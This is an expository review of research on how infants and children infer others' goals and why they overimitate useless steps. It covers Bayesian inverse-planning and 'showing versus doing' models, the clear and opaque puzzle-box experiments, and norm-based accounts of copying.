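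In some mazes, the alien went around the end of a wall instead of through a gap in it. An alien heading for goal B would have used the gap, so the detour suggested that it had a different goal. Participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest moves fitted both equally well. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same path, so they were taking into account whether the alien had passed up a shorter route to B.

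The researchers compared three inverse planning models. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal, and in the second, it may change its goal on the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place it wants to pass through on the way to its final goal. They also tried a rule of thumb that uses only the alien's last move and takes its goal to be wherever that move pointed.

In a second experiment, 16 adults saw the whole path and then judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In a third, 23 adults watched an alien make up to four journeys and then predicted whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting place. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

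| Model | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The high correlations in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, since the rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model. Most of the paths pointed clearly to one destination, which any reasonable method would find. Better evidence comes from the mazes with a gap, where the rule of thumb went wrong, and from the third experiment, in which participants inferred a subgoal when an alien repeatedly detoured through the same spot from different starting points. They did so more readily when the detour was long, but not when an obstacle could explain it.

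No single model fit best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains the behavior they see. To check this, they calculated which model best accounted for the aliens' paths, without using the participants' ratings. In each experiment, that model also best matched the ratings. However, the experimenters drew the paths themselves, and people may not sort others' goals the same way outside the laboratory. Participants also knew from the start that the aliens had intentions, and in the first two experiments the possible destinations were marked on the screen, whereas an infant watching an adult with a lamp has to work out both whether the adult has intentions and what the possible goals are.

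### Children and infants weighing effort against reward

In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that children's expectation of rational action is a naive utility calculus. They distinguish costs and rewards that are the same for everyone from those that differ between people. Suppose a child sees a puppet leave a cookie on a high shelf and eat a cracker from a low one. The puppet may dislike cookies, or it may be bad at climbing. A child who knows that the puppet loves cookies can conclude that climbing is the problem. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite work by the same group for the view that, by age five, children assume that other people plan to maximize utility, and ask whether infants' earliest understanding of others starts from a similar assumption.

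Some evidence on infants comes from tests of whether they can infer a hidden part of a scene. Wik describes a 2003 study by Csibra and colleagues in which 12-month-olds watched a character jump while a screen hid the ground beneath it. They looked longer when the screen came away and there was no obstacle, as though they had assumed there was one. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern.

Liu and colleagues tested whether 10-month-olds infer how much a character values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it. In their first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character that could approach either of two others. To reach the first, it jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. It reached and refused each target equally often, and all the jumps took the same time. If jumping the three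 barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character, and the second between 2 and 3.

The infants then saw the character stand between the two targets on level ground and go to one of them. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it went to the target it had worked less hard for, and 21.8 seconds when it went to the other. The longer looks suggest that they had expected it to choose the target it had worked harder for.

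But the character had jumped higher and moved faster for the second target, so infants might have been responding to speed or path length. In the second experiment, another 24 infants saw it climb ramps of different steepness. In the third, 32 infants saw it leap across gaps of different widths, which required no extra height. The results were similar, at 30.9 against 27.1 seconds and 23.1 against 17.5 seconds. Across all 80 infants, there was a modest difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers predicted its direction only before the second and third experiments, and they preregistered the design and analysis of the third.

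Liu and colleagues also compared computational models of these results and of earlier infant studies. A model that combined abstract costs and rewards accounted for all of them, while models that used cost alone, reward alone or particular visual cues did not. The researchers don't know whether infants think of cost as effort that someone feels or as physical force, or whether they would treat risk and mental effort as costs too. Liu (2021) still regards it as an open question whether infants have one coherent theory of what people want, see and can do. The infants in these experiments only watched, so the results don't show whether they would use what they inferred to decide what to copy.

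### Showing versus doing

The models described so far assume that the demonstrator is only trying to complete the task, but a teacher often acts differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who wants a beginner to learn that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food, and who deliberately washes her hands where the beginner can see.

Their model has three steps. "Doing" is softmax planning for a goal. "Observing" is inverse planning, in which a watcher who assumes doing uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. "Showing" is choosing the behavior that would lead such a watcher to the right answer:

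P(behavior | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | behavior, observing)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how carefully the teacher chooses examples. To teach the idea of even numbers, for instance, the examples 2, 18 and 202 are better than 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw is equally likely to produce either set. A learner who sees only twos will probably think the lesson is about the number 2.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 adults moved across a small grid to one of three goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the "showing" group for how well a partner did after watching them. To reach a goal above and to the right of the start, a player could go up and then right, or right and then up. Going right first was also the way to another goal in the lower right, so going up first was clearer to a watcher. On trials with such a choice, the showing group took the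 clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment, with 58 adults, used colored tiles that could be safe or make players lose points. Players doing the task took efficient routes. Players showing it went out of their way to cross safe colors, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and moved back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for players doing the task. The showing model fitted their behavior better than a planning model did, even when the planning model could behave more randomly. Both groups won about the same number of points, though. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much extra effort people would make to be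 clear.

How an observer should interpret a detour depends on whether the demonstrator seems to be doing the task or showing it to someone. An observer who assumes doing has to attribute the detour to carelessness or an odd goal, while one who assumes showing can take it as a sign of what matters. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, call the first observer literal and the second pragmatic. They compare the difference to how people understand language. If a friend says he ate some of the pizza, most people conclude that some is left, because he would have said "all" if he had finished it. In the later model, a demonstrator can have both aims at once, like a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how to tie them. The researchers use the distinction to help explain findings on imitation in infants and children.

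The lamp example shows that teaching doesn't always make a demonstration more informative. If the demonstrator is showing and the infant assumes so, the 2016 formula with α of 3 gives a hands-free posterior of about 0.85, compared with 0.65 for doing. With α of 1, it gives only 0.47, because such a teacher would use her head about a quarter of the time even when only the light mattered, more often than someone who was simply turning on the lamp.

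Király and colleagues' results with ignored infants are a problem for the simpler model. Its calculation doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator addresses the infant, so the blanket should have affected the ignored infants too, but it didn't. Perhaps these infants inferred that the demonstrator liked using her head but saw no reason to adopt the preference themselves. The model would then need a further assumption about when observers come to share a demonstrator's rewards. Under natural pedagogy, ostensive cues would be the trigger.

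### Problems for the models

Any behavior is consistent with an endless number of goals. Baker and colleagues point out that a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one, because an observer can add a subgoal for every turn in the path. For example, an observer could explain a commuter's slightly wandering route home by supposing that he wanted to visit each point along it. Giving complicated goals lower priors in a Bayesian model counters this problem, but the researcher has to choose those priors.

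Suppose the lamp example also includes a prior probability of 0.1 that the demonstrator has sore wrists, so that using a hand lowers her utility by 5, and a prior of 0.7 that only the light matters. The posterior that the manner matters then falls from 0.65 to about 0.51. A quarter of the posterior probability goes to sore wrists, which would give an infant with healthy wrists no reason to copy her.

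Very young infants may face the same ambiguity. A person who reaches for the toy on the left may want that toy or may just want something from that spot. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida) pooled experiments on how infants aged two to four months react when someone's goal changes. The experiments had 18 conditions and 386 infants in all, but only three conditions made clear whether the goal was the object or its location. In the analysis that fitted best, infants reacted more strongly in those three conditions, by about 3.4 seconds of looking. A Bayesian observer should show the same pattern, because it can't form a firm expectation when the evidence fits two goals equally. However, a second analysis, which allowed for more differences between experiments, left the effect uncertain, and three conditions provide little evidence for any conclusion.

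These models also require a lot of computation. To infer a goal, an observer has to plan for every candidate goal, and in Baker and colleagues' third experiment both the final goal and the subgoal could be any square of a 17-by-8 grid, giving about 18,000 combinations. If the observer also has to infer what the demonstrator believes, exact planning becomes intractable. Showing adds more computation, because the teacher has to plan around the learner's inferences. Ho and colleagues reply that they are describing the problem people solve and what a good solution would be, without claiming that people do these calculations. That is a reasonable defense, but it means that a close fit doesn't show how an adult, let alone an infant, infers the goal. A simple rule might work most of the time, as looking at the last move did in the first maze experiment.

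Demonstrators also make mistakes, but softmax represents only random slips, which are rarer the worse their consequences. A visitor who pushes hard on a door that opens toward him is acting sensibly on a false belief, and an observer who assumes the visitor knows how the door works might conclude that he wants to keep it shut. Baker and colleagues assume that the alien can see the whole maze, so their models can't represent this kind of error.

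These models also assume that every move succeeds. They would have to allow for failed actions to apply to Meltzoff's 18-month-olds, who saw an adult's hand slip off each end of a dumbbell. Pulling at both ends in turn would then be likely if the adult wanted to take the dumbbell apart and unlikely if he wanted almost anything else, so an observer could infer the goal without seeing it reached.

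## The view that children copy extra steps to learn hidden causes

In inverse planning, the observer already knows how the world works and has to infer what the demonstrator wants. A child watching an adult open a puzzle box can often see that she wants the sticker inside, but may not be able to tell which of her actions got it out. Some researchers think children copy steps that do nothing because they treat an adult's actions as evidence about how an object works.

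### The opaque box and the clear box

If learners copy to cope with hidden causes, they should copy less when they can see the causes. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested this with two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each box had a hole in the top, closed by a bolt, and a hole in the front, closed by a door. The reward lay at the bottom of a sloping tube behind the door.

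The demonstrator hit the bolt with a rod, pushed or dragged the bolt out, and put the rod into the top hole, where it only struck a barrier. She then lifted or slid the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Only the actions at the front were necessary. Observers could see the rod stop at the barrier in the clear box but not in the opaque one. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so observers could not see the reward and aim for it.

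The learners were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six, born in the wild and living in a Ugandan sanctuary, and 16 children aged three and four. Each watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then did the same with the other box. Half of each group started with the opaque box. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so she told the children in the main experiment to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room while a hidden camera filmed them.

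Horner and Whiten calculated the percentage of each learner's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The table gives the median for each group.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step of putting the rod into the top hole, then almost stopped when they moved to the clear box. Those that started with the clear box ignored the top hole and mostly kept ignoring it after switching to the opaque box, as if they remembered what they had learned. The children put the rod into the top hole at about the same high rate with either box.

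Two further tests suggest that the chimpanzees could understand what they saw in the clear box. In the first, they chose between two rakes, only one of which touched the food or would touch it when pulled, and they chose correctly in a median of 80 percent of trials. In the second, a clear panel blocked the food in front of one rake, and they chose correctly in 75 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

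The children probably also had some understanding of how the box worked, since Horner and Whiten cite other experiments in which children of this age correctly predicted which changes to a device would matter. The demonstrator's presence does not explain the copying either, because she was outside. The children typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which removed the evidence of what they had done.

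Horner and Whiten thought that children might pay more attention to actions than chimpanzees do, and might assume that every action is intended. In an earlier study by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a mistaken step when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator, however, repeated the useless step in every demonstration and never called it a mistake.

Tennie (2010) objects to calling the chimpanzees' behavior imitation because poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them, so they may have learned only which hole to poke. The chimpanzees did tend to open the door the way they had seen it opened. Those that had watched it being lifted then lifted it in a median of 96 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for those that had watched it being slid. But the door moves differently in the two cases, which makes this a bidirectional control, in Zentall's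 term, and weaker evidence of action copying. Tennie accepts that the chimpanzees were sensitive to causal information, which is the most important finding here.

Very young children behave more like the chimpanzees. McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, gave similar clear and opaque boxes to children aged 23 and 30 months, who mostly performed only the necessary steps with either box. This fits poorly with a causal explanation, which predicts the most copying when the causes are hidden. But the toddlers may have found the full sequence too hard to remember or carry out. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers overimitate more than younger ones, which they attribute partly to basic cognitive limits that ease with age.

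### Copy all, refine later

Whiten and his colleagues have proposed that people first copy everything and then improve on it, an idea known as "copy all, refine later." Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe this as assuming that every action is relevant in some way and possibly dropping some later. Copying a useless step usually wastes a few seconds, whereas leaving out a necessary one may prevent the result altogether. A child who learns to use many new objects might therefore do better to copy by default than to judge each step, even if this is sometimes wasteful.

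This refining can happen only if the child leaves out a step at some point. A child who always taps the box before opening the door always gets the sticker, and so never finds out that the tap did nothing.

If copying is a general default, it should also occur outside the laboratory, where nobody is presenting a lesson. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a transparent puzzle box among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. An experimenter pretending to be a visitor opened it within sight of a real visitor, using the same kind of useless steps at the top. She laughed at the note inside, put it back and walked on. Of 100 people who saw her do this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 people who had not seen anyone use the box. Adults copied about as much as children.

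None of the visitors realized that they were in an experiment, so they weren't trying to please a researcher. However, the two experimenters scored the visitors' actions by watching them, and one had given the demonstration, so they knew who had seen it. They also moved some visitors who reached the box before the demonstration into the comparison group, so assignment was not fully random. These flaws are unlikely to account for a difference as large as 84 percent against 15 percent. The reason the visitors copied is less clear, because someone who finds a box among a zoo's games might reasonably think that removing the bolt is part of the game.

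### Automatic causal encoding

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children copy extra steps because they believe the steps are necessary. In the "copy all" account, by contrast, a child can copy a step while doubting that it matters. On their view, when children watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, they automatically store each purposeful action as one of the causes of the result. Lyons and colleagues call this automatic causal encoding. It would usually help children, because they grow up among tools and devices whose workings they can't see. But it would also lead them to mistake an adult's useless step for part of how the object works, and so to copy it.

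The two accounts differ on whether a child with good reason to skip the useless steps will do so. A child who copies by default should be able to skip them, whereas a child who believes the steps are necessary should mostly keep copying them.

Lyons and colleagues began by training 63 children aged three to five to notice useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar clear containers, adding useless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the child which actions were necessary and which were silly, praised correct answers and corrected mistakes. He then opened an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, using both necessary and useless steps, and took out a toy turtle. He told the child to get the turtle out any way they wanted, and left the room.

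The children copied the useless steps on all three objects. Another 62 children had the same training but had to open the objects without seeing anyone do it, and few of them performed the useless steps. Compared with this group, children who saw a demonstration had 147 times the odds of performing the useless step on one object, 22 times the odds on another and 5 times the odds on the third. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as those who had done worst.

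Children were less faithful in how they performed each step. On one of the objects, the Cage, some children saw the experimenter use a badly placed handle to turn a basket, which was an unnecessary step. Of those who copied the turning, 78 percent chose an easier way to do it. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children store the changes an adult makes to an object but can improve on the movements. By the definitions used here, much of this overimitation is therefore closer to result emulation, repeated step by step, than to action copying. The finding also makes habit alone a poor explanation, since a child who copied out of habit would presumably have used the awkward handle too.

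In a follow-up, the experimenter told each child that the study was over, then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back. He asked the child to check while he hurried to prepare for the next participant. Copying of the extra steps did not fall reliably on two of the objects. On the third, the Puzzle Box, it fell substantially but stayed at about four times the rate among children who had never seen a demonstration. Each child had already opened the object once, so this drop might be the kind of refinement the "copy all" account predicts.

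The experimenter reminded 29 new children of the feather, warned them that he might do something "silly and extra" this time too, and told them to do only what was necessary. They copied the useless steps about as often as the children in the original experiment. But each child had only one of two objects, so the groups had about 15 children each, and a moderate effect of the warning could have gone unnoticed.

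Lyons and colleagues also looked for a case in which children would stop copying. If children copy extra steps because they believe the steps have an effect, they should stop when that belief would be absurd. Even three-month-olds seem surprised when one object moves another without touching it, so the researchers built an object in two halves, called the Igloo. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other. A connector joined the halves for some children, and a gap separated them for the rest. The experimenter's actions were the same in both cases.

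The odds of copying the useless action were about five times as high when the halves were connected. When they were not, the rate of the action did not differ significantly from that among children who had seen no demonstration. This is the best evidence that the children were thinking about causes, because someone who copies just to join in has no obvious reason to care about the connector. Another possible explanation is that children saw the separate halves as two objects, and concluded that what the adult did to one had nothing to do with getting the turtle from the other. The evidence is also modest, since it comes from 29 children and is only just significant (p = 0.04).

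In 2011, Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues had children race an orangutan puppet to get a prize out of a puzzle box. The children performed the useless steps even though each one slowed them down, and over repeated races they did the steps faster instead of leaving them out. This is what one would expect if they thought the steps were necessary, but they may have thought the steps were part of the rules of the race.

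Lyons and colleagues infer what the children believed from what they did. Some later results fit their explanation. Marsh (2019), for instance, found that children overimitated more with new boxes than with familiar ones, where there is less to learn. But according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 percent of children copied at least one useless step on familiar objects, and those who had copied a step rated it sillier afterwards than those who hadn't.

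### A Bayesian model of which steps matter

Whether it is sensible to copy a step depends on how likely the step is to matter. Researchers can't easily judge this with an ordinary puzzle box because they don't know how strongly a child already suspected that the bolt did something. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* by using unfamiliar toys and controlling the evidence the children saw.

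They point out that most earlier experiments showed children only one way of getting the result, whereas in everyday life people see the same task done in different ways. The first time someone watches a cook make a peanut butter sandwich, they may think that wiping the hands is part of opening the jar. After watching a few more times, they will notice that the cook always turns the lid but doesn't always wipe her hands.

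The model represents a learner who sees sequences of actions, some followed by a result and some not. Suppose a demonstrator squeezes a toy (A), knocks on it (B) and pulls its handle (C), and it plays music. The cause might be ABC, BC or C alone. The learner considers only sequences that end with the last action, since the music followed that one. A hypothesis is a set of sequences that each make the toy play, because more than one may work.

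The likelihood is 1 if the hypothesis fits what happened and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the learner sees D, B and C followed by silence, that rules out every hypothesis in which BC or C works.

The prior depends on two assumptions about what children expect. One is that most effects have few causes. The other is that adults don't usually perform unnecessary actions, so longer sequences are more likely to be causes than shorter ones. The probability of including a sequence of n actions in a hypothesis is:

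probability = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−β × (n − 2)))

A low p means the learner expects few causes, and a high β means the learner expects each of the adult's actions to be needed. (This β is unrelated to the β in softmax planning.) The values that best fitted the children in the experiment were 0.1 for p and 1.4 for β, which make the probability 0.31 for a sequence of three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one.

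The learner uses Bayes' rule to find the posterior probability of each hypothesis. To play the toy, it picks a hypothesis according to those probabilities and then randomly picks a sequence that would work if the hypothesis were true. It therefore usually tries the sequence most likely to work but sometimes tries another.

A learner who sees ABC and then DBC make music performs BC with probability 0.34, ABC and DBC with probability 0.28 each, and C with probability 0.09. BC is the most probable choice, although nobody has demonstrated it by itself. If DBC had failed, the learner would choose ABC every time.

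After a single successful demonstration of ABC, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.74 that the learner will perform the whole sequence. A sensible learner would therefore usually copy every step once if the causes were hidden and adults rarely wasted effort.

### What children did with different evidence

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the model with 81 children aged about three and a half to nearly six. The toys were a ball covered in rubbery bumps and a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. The experimenter said that her toy played music but that she didn't know how to make it go, and suggested trying some things. She then tried five sequences of three actions, doing each sequence twice, and seemed pleased or disappointed by the result. In fact, she controlled the music remotely.

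Each child saw one of three patterns of evidence. In the table, a plus sign means the toy played music, and the letters stand for actions such as knocking, rolling and shaking. The last four columns give the number of children who made each response. The toy played as soon as a child performed C, and only the actions up to that point counted.

| Pattern | Sequences shown | Whole sequence | B then C | C alone | Something else |
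|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

In the ABC pattern, the toy played only after the same three actions, and nearly all the children who copied a successful sequence copied all of it. In the BC pattern, the first action varied between successes, and seven children left it out. In the C pattern, every sequence worked, and eight children went straight to the final action. These last two results are the most telling because the children had never seen anyone perform just the shorter sequence, so they must have worked out which steps to drop.

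The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Buchsbaum and colleagues chose the values of p and β to fit those same choices, and there were only a few kinds of response to predict. The fit is also loose in places. For the ABC pattern, the formula gives a probability of about 78 percent to the whole sequence and about 22 percent to BC, but the children who did one or the other split 20 to 1.

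The model also cannot predict much of what children did. Across the three patterns, 25 of the 81 children did something else, such as performing B, E and C, which nobody had demonstrated. Buchsbaum and colleagues consider these responses a mixture of exploration and mistakes. They were more common when the evidence was harder to interpret, as one would expect if children explore more when unsure. A learner in the model never explores, because it performs only sequences it thinks might work.

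### When the demonstrator is a teacher

The experimenter in that study said she didn't know how the toy worked, so the children could learn little from the fact that she always used three actions. If she had known, they could have wondered why she didn't show them a shorter way.

Suppose a child sees one demonstration in which actions A, B and C make a toy play music. The child considers two possibilities, that all three actions are needed or that B and C are enough, and gives each a probability of 0.5 (an invented number).

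If the demonstrator is exploring, she doesn't know which possibility is true, so she is just as likely to try A, B and C whether or not all three are needed. If that likelihood is 0.3, each possibility gets a score of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the child's belief that all three are needed stays at 0.5.

A teacher who knows how the toy works would choose an informative demonstration. Suppose she would show A, B and C with probability 0.9 if all three were needed, but with probability 0.1 if B and C were enough, since she would then usually leave out A. If the child starts with a belief of 0.5 in each possibility, the scores are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The child's belief that all three actions are needed rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

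When the child thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to be exploring or teaching, the average likelihoods are 0.6 if all three actions are needed and 0.2 if they aren't, and the child's belief that all three are needed rises to 0.75. The child sees the same actions and hears the same music in each case, and only the assumed reason for the actions differs.

In the full model, the teacher chooses demonstrations as in Ho and colleagues' later model of showing. Buchsbaum and colleagues predicted that children would be much more likely to copy all three actions after seeing the BC pattern from a teacher than from someone exploring.

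They tested this with 27 new children. The experimenter said she would show them how her toy worked, and that she would do some things that made it play music and some that didn't. The sequences and results were the same as before.

| Demonstrator, BC pattern | Whole sequence | B then C | C alone | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

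The clearest effect of teaching was that it stopped children from discovering the shortcut, as none of the taught children left out the opening action. The number who copied a whole sequence rose only from 10 to 14, and nearly half of the children did something else. The correlation between the model's predictions and the children's behavior was 0.99. This was a fairer test of the model because the researchers kept the values of p and β from the earlier experiment.

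Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a trade-off in which teaching helps children learn the intended lesson quickly but limits the hypotheses they consider. A child who trusts the teacher has less reason to try leaving a step out, and so is less likely to find out that it is useless. The "copy all, refine later" strategy would then work worst for the steps that adults teach most deliberately.

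### What the model leaves unexplained

Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that overimitation can be a rational response to a knowledgeable teacher. This explanation is strongest for an opaque toy, about which the child has no other information. With the clear boxes, children can see that the rod doesn't reach the reward, so they should start out doubting that the step matters.

Suppose the child in the example first thinks there is a 0.05 chance that A is needed. One demonstration by a teacher raises this to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32, so the child should still think that A is probably useless. Three demonstrations would raise it to about 0.97 if the child counted each as a separate choice by the teacher. This might explain why children copied in Horner and Whiten's experiment, where they saw three demonstrations before their first attempt. But Lyons and colleagues demonstrated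 each object only once and still found a great deal of copying. The model could explain this only if children put very little trust in what they can see, or think that teachers almost never add a useless step.

In a later preprint, *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues tested 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys on a two-action sequence. They concluded that only the children combined social and physical evidence rationally.

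The warning experiment is harder for this view to explain. If an adult says that he may do something silly, a rational learner should treat his extra steps as weaker evidence that those steps are needed. In the example, suppose that the warning raises the probability of seeing the demonstration if A is useless from 0.1 to 0.5. The child's belief that all three actions are needed would then reach only 0.64 instead of 0.9, and copying should fall. Lyons and colleagues found no reliable fall, which fits an automatic process better than a flexible one. But an automatic process doesn't explain why the children Buchsbaum tested left out steps when the evidence changed, or why they left out fewer when the demonstrator was teaching.

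The two sets of results may be compatible. The children Buchsbaum tested saw repeated evidence that some actions made no difference, while the children Lyons tested saw one successful demonstration and had only the adult's words and their own view of the mechanism to suggest that some actions were unnecessary. Perhaps children give up a causal belief more readily when they see the effect occur without the supposed cause than when they have to reason that the cause couldn't work. Neither group of researchers tested this directly.

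The model also ignores the time and effort that acting takes. In a race, a child who thought a step had a 0.3 chance of mattering would usually do better to skip it at first and go back if necessary. Because each child gave only one response, nobody can tell whether individual children weigh several possibilities, as the model assumes, or whether each settles on one and the group happens to match the probabilities.

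These calculations assume that the child only wants the toy to play or the box to open. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that children who repeatedly see actions with no physical effect may suspect a social purpose, as in manners or rituals. In that case, knowing that a step does nothing to the box wouldn't be a reason to leave it out.

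## The view that children copy to follow norms and to belong

A step that has no effect on the box may still matter to other people. Clinking glasses does nothing for the drink, but a guest who refuses may seem rude. Two explanations of overimitation start from this idea. According to the norm account, a child who sees an adult deliberately tap a box concludes that tapping is part of how the task is done and that leaving it out is a mistake. According to the affiliation account, the child copies the tap to be like the adult or to be liked by her.

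Copying to follow norms and copying to belong are easy to confuse, because a child who follows a group's rules also comes to resemble its members. But the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If the child follows a norm | If the child wants to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else leaves the step out | The child objects | The child has no reason to object |
| The demonstrator has left the room | The child still copies | The child copies less |
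| The demonstrator is unpleasant | The child copies if she seems to know how it is done | The child copies less |

The second row separates them least well, since children, like adults, may follow a rule more loosely when nobody is watching.

### Correcting a puppet

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) argued that norm learning explains overimitation better than mistaken beliefs about causes do. In 2012, Kenward found that children criticized someone else for leaving out a useless step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy regard this as the first evidence for the norm account in *Why do children overimitate?* (2013). They tested whether children object more to such omissions when an adult presents the whole procedure as the goal.

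The experimenters gave 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds three games. In one, lifting some barriers let a marble roll down a slope and ring a bell. A clock hand on a separate box had no connection to the bell. The demonstrator turned the clock hand, lifted the barriers, and then repeated the sequence once.

For the "goal" group, she announced that she was going to ring the bells. For the "method" group, she first showed that the apparatus could ring a bell. She then said she would show the child something else, which she called "daxing," a made-up word. Each child had a turn while she pretended to be busy writing. A puppet then had two turns. It turned the clock hand in only one of them, but the bell rang both times.

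If the puppet rings the bell without turning the clock hand, a child who thought the turning helped should see that it didn't and have no reason to object. A child who copied only to be like the demonstrator should not care what the puppet does. But a child who thinks that turning the clock hand is part of daxing should judge that the puppet has played wrongly, even though the bell rings.

Children objected in 29 percent of the turns in which the puppet skipped the useless step, and hardly ever when it included the step. About half of them objected at least once. In 84 percent of the clear objections, they used the language of rules, such as telling the puppet it "must" do it like this. The method group objected more than the goal group, and the difference remained when the researchers counted only objections made after the bell rang.

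After each turn, the demonstrator also asked whether the puppet had played correctly. Five-year-olds in both groups said more often than chance that the puppet was wrong to leave the step out and right to include it. Three-year-olds did not, although they too had objected during the game. Keupp and colleagues suspect the question was too hard for them.

These questions, and a warm-up in which the puppet deliberately made mistakes, may have encouraged children to look for errors, but that wouldn't explain why they treated the omission as the error. The comparison between the groups is harder to interpret because the method group both heard a special name and saw the bell ring beforehand, and either might have made the difference.

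The children's own copying supports the norm account less clearly. Every child copied a useless step in at least one game on the first turn, and all but one did so on the second. The account predicts more copying in the method group, but the rates did not differ reliably, possibly because they were already high in both groups. Copying was also much more common than objecting. Some children may have been too shy to correct the puppet, while others may have copied without thinking that everyone had to. Keupp and colleagues suggest that many children in the goal group saw the step as the adult's personal habit, like a soccer player's dance after scoring, which a fan can copy without believing that it is part of soccer. The researchers expect other motives, including confusion about causes, to explain overimitation in other circumstances.

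### Nested goals

The norm account depends on the fact that people can describe the same behavior at several levels. An adult at a puzzle box is sliding a door, opening the box, getting a toy and perhaps playing a game, all at once.

A smaller action can contribute to a larger one in two ways. It can be a means to an end, as when someone slides open the door of a box to get a toy, and any other way of opening the box would do as well. It can also be part of what counts as doing the larger action, as kicking the ball can be part of scoring in soccer. A player who carries the ball over the line in her hands has not scored, because the rules restrict how the ball may be moved.

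A child who sees an adult make an unnecessary tap before opening a door to get a toy has to decide what the adult is doing. If she is just getting the toy, the child can leave out the tap. If she is showing how a game is played, leaving it out would break the rules. A child can therefore understand that the tap doesn't open the door and still copy it. Keupp and colleagues consider "overimitation" the wrong word for such copying.

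This is close to the inference in the lamp example, in which the infant judges whether the manner matters to the demonstrator. The norm account adds that children take the manner to be binding on other people too, which is why their objections to the puppet are relevant. It explains less about how a child tells a shared rule from one person's habit. Children sometimes objected even in the goal group, where the adult had talked only about ringing the bells. Keupp and colleagues suggest that young children may be too ready to see norms, much as they are too ready to assume that objects exist for a purpose.

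If children weigh several goals, they should copy less when the useless step conflicts with something more important. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a step that sometimes destroyed a valuable item belonging to someone else. Children copied the step less when it destroyed the item, and they also criticized others less for skipping it. They still copied it more when the adult had presented the task as a convention rather than as a way to get a result.

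Norms can also favor efficiency. A soccer player who doesn't try to win breaks an expectation of the game. Keupp and colleagues point out that children might therefore criticize a competitor for including a useless step. Their experiment did not test this, since the puppet wasn't competing with anyone.

### Instrumental and conventional readings

The psychologist Cristine Legare and her colleagues similarly distinguish two ways of interpreting an action. In the instrumental interpretation, the action is a way to produce a result, and a learner may look for a better way. In the conventional interpretation, the action is what people do on such an occasion, as in a ritual, and a learner should reproduce it closely. Legare and her colleagues study which features of a demonstration lead children to each interpretation.

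*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes experiments in which three- to six-year-olds copied useless steps more when adults introduced the steps in terms of social convention than when the adults talked about the result.

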